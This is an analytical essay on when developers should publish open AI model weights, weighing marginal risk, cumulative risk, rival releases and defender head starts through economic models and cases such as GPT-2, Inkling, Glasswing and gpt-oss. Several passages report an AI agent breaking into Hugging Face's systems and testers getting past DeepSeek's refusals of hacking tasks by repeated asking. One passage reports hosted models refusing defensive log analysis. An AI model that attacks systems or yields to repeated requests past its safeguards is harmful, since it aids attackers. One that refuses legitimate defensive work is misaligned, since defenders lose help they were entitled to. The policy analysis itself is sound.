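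Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce consistent propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by three versions of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

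OpenAI kept to its staged release schedule for GPT-2 even after others had replicated the work and published larger models, because it wanted to give future developers an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staging had done little good in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but agreed that it set a useful precedent.

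The copy reduced the option value of the last two months or so of waiting, because OpenAI could no longer stop people from getting a model of that size, whatever it learned after August. OpenAI still had exclusive control for six months, far longer than Stability AI had in 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

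GPT-2 is poor evidence on whether delay prevents harm, because there was little harm to prevent. OpenAI found no serious misuse before or after the students published their replication.

### The marginal-risk test

Two students couldn't train a copy of a leading model today. Such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, so a substitute is more likely to come from another company. The argument has changed accordingly. Developers now ask how much risk a release would add to what people can already do with existing models and tools. This is its marginal risk:

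marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it.

Tse and colleagues write that, by this test, an open model adds minimal risk if people can already get the same capabilities cheaply elsewhere. The test is popular partly because developers can compare two models, whereas nobody can reliably estimate the total risk of a rare catastrophe. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six of which allowed for comparisons with competitors' models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes such a comparison, which OpenAI made before publishing gpt-oss-120b.

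The earlier example shows how this reasoning can remove the value of waiting. Suppose only a fraction m of the harm would be new, because people can already cause the rest with other models. Publishing now is then worth 18 − 10m, while waiting to learn whether the model is dangerous is still worth 16.2. Waiting is better only if m is above 0.18. If more than 82% of the harm would happen anyway, the developer should publish without finding out.

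But this calculation treats all the benefits as new. If people can already do the harm with comparable weights, they can probably get much of the benefit from them too. If benefits and harms shrink by the same fraction, publishing now is worth 8m and waiting is worth 16.2m, so waiting is better however small m is. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the added risk of a release against its added benefit. Even if a developer is right that its model is nearly harmless because equivalents exist, it can't also claim that the world urgently needs the model.

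Equal capability doesn't guarantee that marginal risk is zero, either. For misuse, Williams and colleagues write, attackers would also have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, also become more common as more people use risky models. Williams and colleagues were writing about companies that weaken their safeguards to match a competitor's, but the same conditions apply to publishing weights.

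### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

In July 2026, Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that accepts text, images and audio. Axios noted that Murati had been at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Thinking Machines says its main question was whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

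The company's own tests covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, requests for harmful content, and misuse of the model when it can operate other software. The company also tested harmful prompts alongside harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations got early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking capabilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also retrained the model to see how dangerous others could make it. The internal results were similar to those of other open-weight models, and the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

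Thinking Machines also wrote that such a finding is "important but not sufficient". A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still make a harmful capability easier to use, so the company sensibly also considered how accessible and customisable Inkling was and what its image and audio abilities added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares the model with five open and three closed ones, but it has no audio scores for the open models, so it offers no open baseline for audio.

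The model card gives scores for general ability and for refusing harmful requests, but only the conclusion of the dangerous-capability tests. Readers can't tell whether Inkling was far below the most dangerous open model or just level with it. The difference matters if the next developer includes Inkling in its own baseline.

### How small steps add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still produce a large increase together. For example, suppose existing open models create a 1% chance of a serious attack each year. Developers A, B and C then release models in turn, and each allows itself to add up to 0.5 percentage points to the risk that exists when it releases. After all three releases, the annual chance could be as high as 2.5%.

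| Release | Yearly chance of a serious attack | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | – | – |
| A's first | 1.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B's first | 1.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C's first | 2.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| A's second | 2.6% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| B's second | 3.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C's second | 3.4% | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Every release passes the test, but after six releases the risk has more than tripled. If the developers had measured the increase from the starting level, the second release would have failed. Each developer still judged its own contribution correctly, because nobody can recall published weights and it was right to take the earlier models as given. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring such increases in absolute terms, as the table does, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from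 shark attacks.

The sequence of releases also removes each developer's incentive to test its model. Suppose a month of testing could reveal a danger common to all these models. Each developer would accept the delay to avoid adding a full percentage point of risk, but not to avoid the 0.4 points its own release adds. No developer will run the test, even though the releases together add 2.4 points.

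*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can also get a large step through the test by dividing it into smaller ones. A model that would add 1.2 points at once fails, but three versions that add 0.4 each all pass. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 was somewhat similar. It compared the full model with the version it had published in August and found a credibility gain of 0.19, but the gain over the version it had published in May was 0.84. In OpenAI's defence, it had spent the months between releases looking for misuse, which a developer that divides its release just to pass the test wouldn't do.

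One remedy is to hold the baseline fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. It recommends that developers say which one they use, because many don't. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency in reporting. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with earlier open-weight releases as a "slippery slope". Tse and colleagues keep the comparison but want developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

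### Published models and expected models

Thinking Machines compared Inkling with models people could already download. A developer can test and retrain such models, and it knows their weights will remain available whatever it does next. The argument is weaker when a developer compares its model with one it only expects a rival to publish.

The company policies that Williams and colleagues examined in 2025 show the difference. Anthropic's allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer was "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's required it to first "rigorously confirm" that this had already happened. Both policies concerned safeguards in general, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights faces the same choice of baseline. A baseline that includes expected releases leaves much more room for error, because the developer has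 to guess both how capable the rival's model will be and whether the rival will release it. Developers that are eager to publish will also find it easy to believe that a rival is about to publish.

Such a forecast can also help make itself true. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Suppose two developers have comparable models and care only about the total effect on the world. If each is sure the other will wait, waiting is worth 16.2 to it and publishing is worth 8, so both wait. If each is sure the other is about to publish, holding back prevents nothing, so any small reason to publish, such as pleasing a customer, is enough, and both publish. The forecasts come true in both cases, although the models and the possible harm are the same. This can produce the same rush as a preemption game, even if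 neither developer gains anything by being first.

This problem arises only if rivals respond to each other. If a group will publish next month whatever anyone else does, a developer should take that into account, as the earlier example does with the probability h. A developer that relies on a forecast of a rival's release should therefore be able to explain why its own decision won't affect what the rival does.

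### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the marginal-risk test can accept that small steps add up but still deny that one developer can stop them. If C in the table refuses to publish and the others soon reach the same capability without it, C has only delayed the capability's arrival. Williams and colleagues find it intuitive that a company would not want to spend time and money on precautions that don't make the world appreciably safer. Defenders can also object that a fixed baseline eventually gives absurd results. Compared with the technology of 2023, almost any new model adds risk, even one weaker than ten models already online, though withholding that model would inconvenience its users without stopping any attackers.

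A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* calculates the marginal risk for a much bigger danger. Suppose that several developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the first one built has a 90% chance of doing so. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and a third raises it by less than three percentage points, to 89.3%.

The arithmetic is correct, but each of the three developers can say the same about itself. Their marginal contributions add up to 8.6 points, less than a tenth of the total risk, and by this method nobody is responsible for the rest. The commenter also agreed that the calculation ignores the possibility of coordination. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that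 its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable.

Anthropic and OpenAI partly concede the point in their policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if the company relaxed its safeguards because of a competitor, it would also press the US government to regulate the overall risk. OpenAI's said the company would announce any such change and stay more protective than the competitor. A promise to stay more protective is hard to keep with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

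The argument that delay changes nothing is strongest for models like Inkling. Three of the open models in its model card beat it on all three coding tests, so withholding it would have made little difference to anyone who wanted a capable open model for programming. If a model is better than everything people can already download, its developer can use this argument only if it expects others to publish comparable models. Once that model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next developer's release.

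## The case that delay still buys time: whom withholding delays

Even when a substitute for a withheld model exists, not everyone can get it. A state's hackers might steal comparable weights, or train a model in secret, long before anyone publishes one. Someone without technical skills who wants to try an attack has to wait for a free download, and a small hospital that wants to find the security holes in its own network may have to wait too. A developer that can't stop a capability from spreading may still affect who gets it first.

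Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* turns this idea into a model in which society's welfare depends on who has the capability and when. Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute and find one at their own rate. Casual misusers don't look for one and use whatever is freely available. The developer can keep the model under controlled access, publish the weights with safeguards trained in, publish them with minimal restrictions, or give selected defenders a head start and publish the weights later.

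### How long each group waits

Sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at rate λ_S, and defenders at rate λ_D. The probability that a group with rate λ has found one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, λ_S is 0.95 a year and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. Nobody has measured these rates, so they are illustrative assumptions, like all the other numbers in the baseline.

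Immediate release gives both groups the capability from the first day. Under controlled access, a group has it for a fraction

λ/(λ + ρ)

of all future time, where the discount rate ρ makes later years count for less. Commey uses a high rate of 35% a year. Adversaries then have the capability for 73% of the time despite the restriction, and defenders for 67%. Withholding takes away more of the defenders' time with the capability (33%) than of the adversaries' (27%). The same happens whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D, and Commey calls it access inversion.

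Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into part of its systems. The agent ran mainly on an unreleased OpenAI research model with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's security team first asked leading hosted models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because the material contained real attack code. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. The case shows that a defender with an account on a hosted model doesn't always have the capability, though Commey cautions against reading too much into it because nobody counted how often hosted models refuse such work.

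### What a release adds by a given date

Total access time doesn't reveal how much a release changes at any particular moment. For that, Commey multiplies the usefulness of the capability to a group, q, by the chance that the group would still have no substitute:

capability added by date t = q × e^(−λt).

In the baseline, q is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. On the first day, a release adds more to adversaries, but their gain shrinks faster because they would have found a substitute sooner. The two gains are equal after about seven months, and after a year the release has added 0.43 to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders. With these numbers, a delay of a few weeks denies more to adversaries than to defenders, but withholding the model forever would deny more to defenders.

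With some other values, a release adds more to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes quickly (1.5 a year) and adversaries slowly (0.2), and a release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year. In another, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but can do five times as much with the capability, so the release still adds more to them (0.68 against 0.61).

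### When release becomes better than control

Even if defenders gain more capability than adversaries, release may be a mistake, because attackers might do more damage with their share than defenders can prevent with theirs. Commey therefore compares total welfare under the two policies. In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to capability. Let D be welfare under open release minus welfare under controlled access, and let H be the total discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. Then

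D(λ_S) = D(0) + H × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ).

D(0) is the difference if adversaries would never find a substitute. The faster they would find one, the more of H will happen anyway, and the less of it counts against release. This is the marginal-risk argument, applied to one group of attackers. Release breaks even at the rate

λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ), with θ = −D(0)/H.

Suppose H is 10, and release would be 6 worse than control if adversaries could get no substitute. Then θ is 0.6 and λ* is 0.525 a year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 23 months on average. If the difference were 9 instead of 6, they would have to find one in less than four months on average for release to be better.

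If release would be 12 worse, no rate is high enough to justify it, because even if adversaries already had a substitute, that would take only 10 off the 12. Commey says this can happen because of severe casual misuse or a large one-time harm from losing control of the weights. At the other extreme, the benefits of open access may be so large that D(0) is positive, and release is then better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

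### A head start for selected defenders

A developer that gives selected defenders early access hopes they will finish their work before adversaries find a substitute. Let μ be the rate at which these defenders put protection in place, and let the head start last τ years. Commey derives their chance of finishing in time:

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction is their chance of winning the race with no time limit, and the rest of the formula accounts for the limit.

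| Length of head start | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast adversaries (μ = 0.5, λ_S = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

In both columns, most of the benefit comes in the first six months. If defenders are slow and adversaries are fast, a longer head start barely helps.

A μ of 2.5 a year means that defenders need about five months on average. Project Glasswing gives some idea of whether that is realistic. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not yet released to the public, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). But by 22 May maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had patched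 only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

As of 2 November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) showed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or about 12%. If maintainers had had those reports for three months on average, the patching rate would be roughly 0.5 a year, the slow case in the table. If they had had them for only one month, it would be about 1.6. Anthropic thinks its count misses some patches. But VulnCheck, a security firm critical of the project, counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's separate public ledger, 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

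Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. The baseline rate of 2.5 therefore looks plausible for companies that repair their own code but too high for open-source software.

### How the policies compare

Commey's full comparison of policies assumes that harm grows more than proportionally as adversaries pull ahead of defenders. In the baseline case, the best policy gives selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years. Publishing safeguarded weights immediately is nearly as good, while controlled access and minimally restricted weights are clearly worse. Commey considers head starts of at most two years and warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

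Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges, and repeated this with wider ranges. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy was best.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
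| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen. With narrower ranges, controlled access comes out best in only 7.7% of combinations. The head start's margin was also negligible in 118 of the 642 combinations where it came out best.

Within the ranges tested, the results depend more on the damage casual misusers would do than on how quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. Controlled access wins 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. It wins 25.3% in the quarter where adversaries find a substitute most slowly and 12.9% in the quarter where they find one fastest.

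The success of safeguarded open weights depends on a similar assumption, that safeguards deter 30% to 85% of casual misuse. Recent open-weight models make this range look generous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026, helped with attacks without refusing. Other developers may train their models to refuse more firmly, but casual misusers can choose whichever open model refuses least.

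### A rival's release reaches everyone at once

In the model, adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, which reasonably describes theft or secret development. But a rival that publishes comparable weights supplies both groups, as well as casual misusers, on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model excludes such common shocks. Under controlled access, the model holds casual misuse at 4% of its unrestricted level forever, as though nobody else would ever publish. Because casual misuse strongly affects the results, this omission makes withholding look better than it is.

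We can include a rival by adding one rate to the model, ν, the rate at which someone publishes comparable weights. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years then falls from e^(−λt) to e^(−(λ + ν)t). For casual misusers λ is close to zero, so this chance depends almost entirely on ν. Suppose the average wait for comparable weights is 95 days. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was this far behind the best public closed models when its weights came out. The next table shows the percentage of the capability that each group would have only because of an immediate release.

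| Time since the release | Casual misusers, no rival | Casual misusers, with a rival | Sophisticated adversaries, no rival | Sophisticated adversaries, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 73% | 92% | 67% |
| 90 days | 100% | 39% | 79% | 31% |
| 180 days | 100% | 15% | 63% | 9% |
| 1 year | 100% | 2% | 39% | 1% |

Withholding weights still delays casual misusers, but only for a limited time. They would wait 26 days on average if a developer withheld its weights for 30 days, 58 days if it withheld them for 90, and 81 days if it withheld them for 180. If the developer never released them, the average wait would be 95 days. Each extra month of withholding adds less delay than the month before, because a rival is more likely to have published already.

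The same rival also weakens the main objection to withholding, which is that it delays defenders more than adversaries. In the baseline, defenders wait 137 days longer than adversaries for a substitute. With a rival that publishes after 95 days on average, the gap shrinks to four days (80 for defenders and 76 for adversaries), because everyone can soon download a comparable model.

The developer's decision stops mattering once comparable weights are public, so ν adds to the discount rate, as the rival's arrival rate did for McDonald and Siegel's unprotected innovator. The effective discount rate rises from 0.35 to 4.19. If θ is still 0.6, the adversary rate above which release beats control rises from 0.525 to about 6.3 a year. Adversaries would have to find their own substitute within about two months on average, instead of 23, for their access to justify release.

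The rival makes the choice between releasing and withholding matter less. Over the whole future, withholding prevents only about a twelfth as much casual misuse as it would without the rival. If the rival's weights are just as useful to everyone else, the benefits of releasing first shrink by roughly the same factor.

These figures assume that a rival is equally likely to publish on any day. If it published on exactly day 95, an immediate release would give casual misusers the full added capability at 30 days and none at a year. The average may also be longer than 95 days for some uses. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did well on a general index of ability but was far behind the leading American models on offensive hacking tasks. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. Few casual misusers could do that themselves, so most would need to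 find a company willing to host it for them.

The option value of waiting also depends on whether a substitute is private or public. In the earlier example, learning whether a model was harmful was worth 9, because publishing a harmful one would do 100 units of harm. Suppose sophisticated adversaries would do half of this harm and casual misusers the other half. If the adversaries secretly obtain a substitute while the developer is testing, the developer can still prevent 50 units of harm by withholding a model that turns out to be dangerous, so the information is worth 4.5. If a rival publishes comparable weights instead, the casual misusers get them too, and the information is worth nothing.

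### A race between patches and attacks

A developer that can only postpone access prevents harm permanently only if someone uses the time to make the harm impossible, for example by repairing vulnerable software. A rival's release also makes this harder. If that release counts as a substitute for the withheld weights, the chance that selected defenders finish within a one-year head start falls from 70% to 34% at the baseline.

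Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model such a race week by week. A developer decides how long to keep a new model from an adversary while a defender already uses it. The defender has to discover a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually over nine weeks. The adversary only has to discover the flaw and build an exploit, and can also work backwards from a published patch. Each player attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model.

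To estimate these probabilities, Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and judge several models by their test results. Their estimates imply that if both sides have Mythos Preview, the adversary needs about seven weeks to prepare an attack on a single flaw, while the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the defender gets Mythos Preview early and the adversary has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the adversary needs about twelve weeks, so the patch ships first.

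When attacker and defender compete over two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's outcome by 3.48 times the damage from one week's exploitation of a flaw that nobody has patched. Landolt and colleagues then used a single flaw and varied the probabilities within the range of their simulated experts' disagreement. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which new model they considered. The best length is much less certain, because it depends on an assumed penalty for delay for which they had no data.

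The game's structure also favours a head start. Its one defender gets the new model on the first day unless the developer withholds it from everybody, so a head start never leaves defenders out. In Commey's baseline, by contrast, defensive work reaches less than half as far when only selected defenders have access as it would under open access. The game has no casual misusers, and its adversary can get a better model only from this developer. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work.

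If an outside model of the same quality reaches the adversary during those 24 weeks, the adversary immediately works at the faster rate and the defender loses its advantage for the rest of the period. If such models take 95 days to arrive on average, the advantage has a 17% chance of lasting all 168 days. On average it lasts 79 days, or about 11 weeks. The outside model is also slightly more likely than not to arrive before the ten weeks the defender needs for a typical patch. Repairs the defender has already made stay in place, so a shortened head start still has some value.

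For hacking, 95 days may again be too short. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed comparable closed ones by four to seven months, a gap it describes as preparation time for defenders. But in April 2026 AISI measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An adversary skilled enough to get around the safeguards on a rival's hosted model wouldn't have to wait for anyone to publish weights.

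The developer in *The Oracle's Gambit* chooses the length of the head start in advance and can't change it. If an outside model arrived in week 11, the developer would keep waiting for 13 more weeks even though the delay no longer held the adversary back. A real developer can watch for outside models and stop waiting when one appears, which makes starting a delay less risky. But it should first check who can use the outside model. If only skilled attackers can, withholding the weights still delays everyone else who would misuse them.

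## The case that moving second can be better: learning from a rival's release

In a preemption game, the first firm to move gains something its rival can't take back. If the second firm instead gains more, because it can copy what worked and avoid what didn't, both firms may wait longer than either would alone. Economists call this a war of attrition, after a biological model of two animals competing for the same prey.

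### Followers that pay less

*Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) changes one assumption in Grenadier's model of competing property developers. In the new version, the second firm to enter a market pays at most half as much to enter as the first, because it can learn from the first firm's mistakes. The first firm earns the market's whole profit, x a year, until the second enters, and then they split it equally.

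In the main example, entry costs the leader 1 and the follower 0.5, the discount rate is 4%, and profit grows by 2% a year on average with a volatility of 0.1. A firm with no rival would enter when x reached 0.0485. The follower has the same threshold because it pays half the cost for half the market. The leader therefore can't expect any time alone in the market, so it needs a market twice as large to justify its cost, and neither firm enters until x reaches 0.097.

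Even then, each firm would rather let the other go first. Dai and colleagues look for an outcome in which both firms behave alike, and find that each must enter at random, at a yearly rate of

(x/2 − rK₁)/(K₁ − K₂),

where K₁ and K₂ are the leader's and follower's costs and r is the discount rate. The numerator is what a firm loses by waiting another year, which is half the market's profit minus the interest on its entry cost. The denominator is what it saves if its rival goes first. When x is 0.1, each firm's rate is only 0.02. The chance that either has entered is 3.57% after one year and 15.4% after four.

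While the market is still too small for anyone to enter, the prospect of this standoff makes the two firms together worth 38.5% less than a single firm with the market to itself. If the two firms could agree in advance on who would lead, the gap would be 27.7%. Customers, who are not part of the model, also lose when nobody enters.

Open-weight release may fit this model quite well. A developer's cost of entry consists of the income it gives up by releasing and its share of any later harm, and a rival's release lowers both. Customers pay less for a closed AI model when they can download a comparable one, and a second release adds less harm than the first. Nobody has measured whether these costs fall by half, as the entry model requires.

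Real developers also differ from each other. If the careful ones all wait for a rival to go first, the first release will probably come from a developer that expects to bear little of the harm.

### When moving first starts a race

Competition can make firms wait longer even when they have nothing to learn from a rival. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes two firms that can each start research toward the same patent. A firm pays a nonrefundable 1 to start, plus 0.4 a year until either firm makes the discovery. Each active firm makes the discovery at a rate of 0.2 a year. The winner gets the whole patent, whose value changes randomly over time.

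A firm that starts may cause its rival to start immediately, leaving each with only an even chance of winning. The first firm effectively chooses when the race begins, and both are better off if it begins late. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints.

| The firm starts research when the patent is worth | Volatility 0.15 | Volatility 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
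| Firm with no rival | 5.20 | 8.12 |
| First of two firms, if they race | 3.48 | 4.11 |
| Second of two firms, if they race | 5.25 | 6.48 |
| Both together, at the best date for both | 6.80 | 10.6 |

At the lower volatility, the firms can't both wait until 6.80, because either would gain by moving first. One starts at 3.48, only 7% above the level at which a lone firm would break even. At the higher volatility, neither would gain by moving first, so both can wait until 10.6, longer than a firm with no rival would wait. More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable but doesn't increase the gain from moving first.

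The race remains possible at the higher volatility if each firm expects the other to move first. Weeds assumes that they will settle on the later date because both do better that way, and calls the alternative "somewhat irrational". That assumption is optimistic when firms can't be sure of each other. Still, Weeds's model suggests that developers are most likely to hold back together when they have a lot left to learn about their own models and expect rivals to respond to any release immediately.

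### How the cost of imitation decides

Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, combine racing and waiting in one model. The first firm pays to develop a product, and the second pays a different amount to imitate it. When imitation is expensive, the firms race to be first, and when it is cheap, each waits for the other to go first. At one cost in between, they do neither, and their combined value is highest.

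The table illustrates this with the duopoly from the discussion of preemption, in which a lone firm enters at a demand of 0.125. It shows each firm's value when demand is 0.080, with the first firm's cost fixed at 1 and the second firm's varied.

| Second firm's cost, as a share of the first's | First firm enters at | Second firm enters at | Value of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.080 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
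| 77% | 0.125 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.25 or later | the same moment | 0.22 |

In the top row, the firms race until leading is worth no more than following (the rent equalisation described earlier). Cheaper imitation makes following more valuable, so at first it raises the value of both firms. In the bottom row, imitation is so cheap that the second firm would follow the first immediately, so both delay entering. At 77%, the first firm enters exactly when it would have without a rival.

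Billette de Villemeur and colleagues took their example from the pharmaceutical industry. Other companies can copy most medicines cheaply unless a patent prevents it. Vaccines are much harder to copy, often because the difficult production steps can't be worked out from the finished product. Open-weight models resemble both. A competitor can download a rival's model and build on it the same day, but the weights don't reveal the data and methods needed to train the next one. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether open-weight developers should race or wait.

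### Learning whether a project is good

*The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms that can each invest in a project that is either good or bad. Both receive occasional signals about which it is, and these are right more often than not. Once one firm invests, both learn whether the project is good, and the other invests only if it is. The first firm gets a larger share of the market if the project is good but bears the whole loss if it is bad.

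Let p be the chance that the project is good, I the cost of investing, and A the extra income that the first firm gets from a good project. Going second is better when

(1 − p) × I > p × A.

In the example, I is 2, A is 0.3, each signal is right 70% of the time, and the firms start with a p of 0.5. One good signal raises p to 0.70. By going second, a firm then avoids an expected loss of 0.6 and gives up only 0.21 in expected income, so each firm wants the other to go first. That remains true until p reaches 0.87, although a firm that knew it had to go first would invest once p reached 0.51. Between those two values, each firm invests at random, with a probability of 45% when good signals outnumber bad ones by one and 76% when they outnumber them by two. When the margin is three, p is 0.93, there is little left to learn, and both firms invest immediately.

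The same two firms can therefore go from waiting to rushing as good news accumulates. If developers of similar models all saw reassuring test results, each would have less to gain from watching a rival release first, and after waiting carefully, several could release in the same week.

Thijssen and colleagues also simulated whether society does better with one firm or two, counting customers' gains as well as profits. Two firms are better when signals are rare or unreliable, because firms learn little by waiting and competition helps customers. One firm is better when signals are frequent and reliable, because two firms race to invest before getting information that would soon have arrived, and sometimes both invest in the same bad project. The simulations cover only cases in which the firms race, and they assume that a bad project harms nobody outside the market. Dangerous model weights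 would harm outsiders, which makes the race even more harmful. The result also implies that developers lose more by racing as safety tests improve.

### What a rival's weights can teach

A developer can learn from a rival's open model by studying the files and by watching what people do with them. It can study the files immediately, retraining the model to see how dangerous it becomes. Watching people takes much longer, because attackers may need months to find a use for a model and usually don't announce it when they do. Thijssen and colleagues assume instead that the truth becomes known as soon as the first firm invests.

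If a developer waits and learns that a rival's model is harmful, the harm has already begun. The developer can still withhold its own model, but this helps only if releasing it would have made things worse.

In the earlier example of a possibly harmful model, learning the truth in time avoided an expected harm of 10. Suppose that after a rival's release, only a fraction m of the model's benefits and harms would still be new, and that the rival's experience reveals the truth about the developer's model with probability c. Leaving aside the cost of delay, what it learns is worth

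10 × c × m,

because it avoids an expected harm of 10m whenever the lesson applies. The trouble is that c and m probably move in opposite directions. If the rival's model is nearly identical, its record is very informative, but a second release would change little. If the rival's model is very different, a second release could do a lot of new harm, but the record says little about it. If c and m always added up to 1, for instance, the lesson would be worth at most 2.5, when both are one half.

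Capability is the most obvious difference that weakens the lesson. Attackers may have ignored a rival's model because it wasn't good enough to help them, and its clean record is then no evidence about how a better model would be used. The hardware a model needs also matters. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is too large to run on ordinary computers, while the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. If few people misuse Kimi K2 at home, that may only be because they can't run it. A restrictive licence keeps some companies from building on a model but won't stop criminals, so it affects the record of ordinary use and accidents more than the record of attacks. A famous developer will also attract more users, which will lead to more accidents.

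### How OpenAI came to delay gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 is a good test of these ideas, because rivals published several comparable models while OpenAI was still testing its own. The company hadn't published a language model's weights since GPT-2. In January 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had been "on the wrong side of history" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). On 31 March, he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that he promised to test it under the company's preparedness framework, its procedure for assessing severe dangers, and to do extra work because people would modify the model after release.

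OpenAI first planned to release its open-weight model in June. Altman then postponed it, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). By 10 July, the press expected the model the following week. On 11 July, Altman postponed it again without setting a new date, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, said the standard was so high because the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

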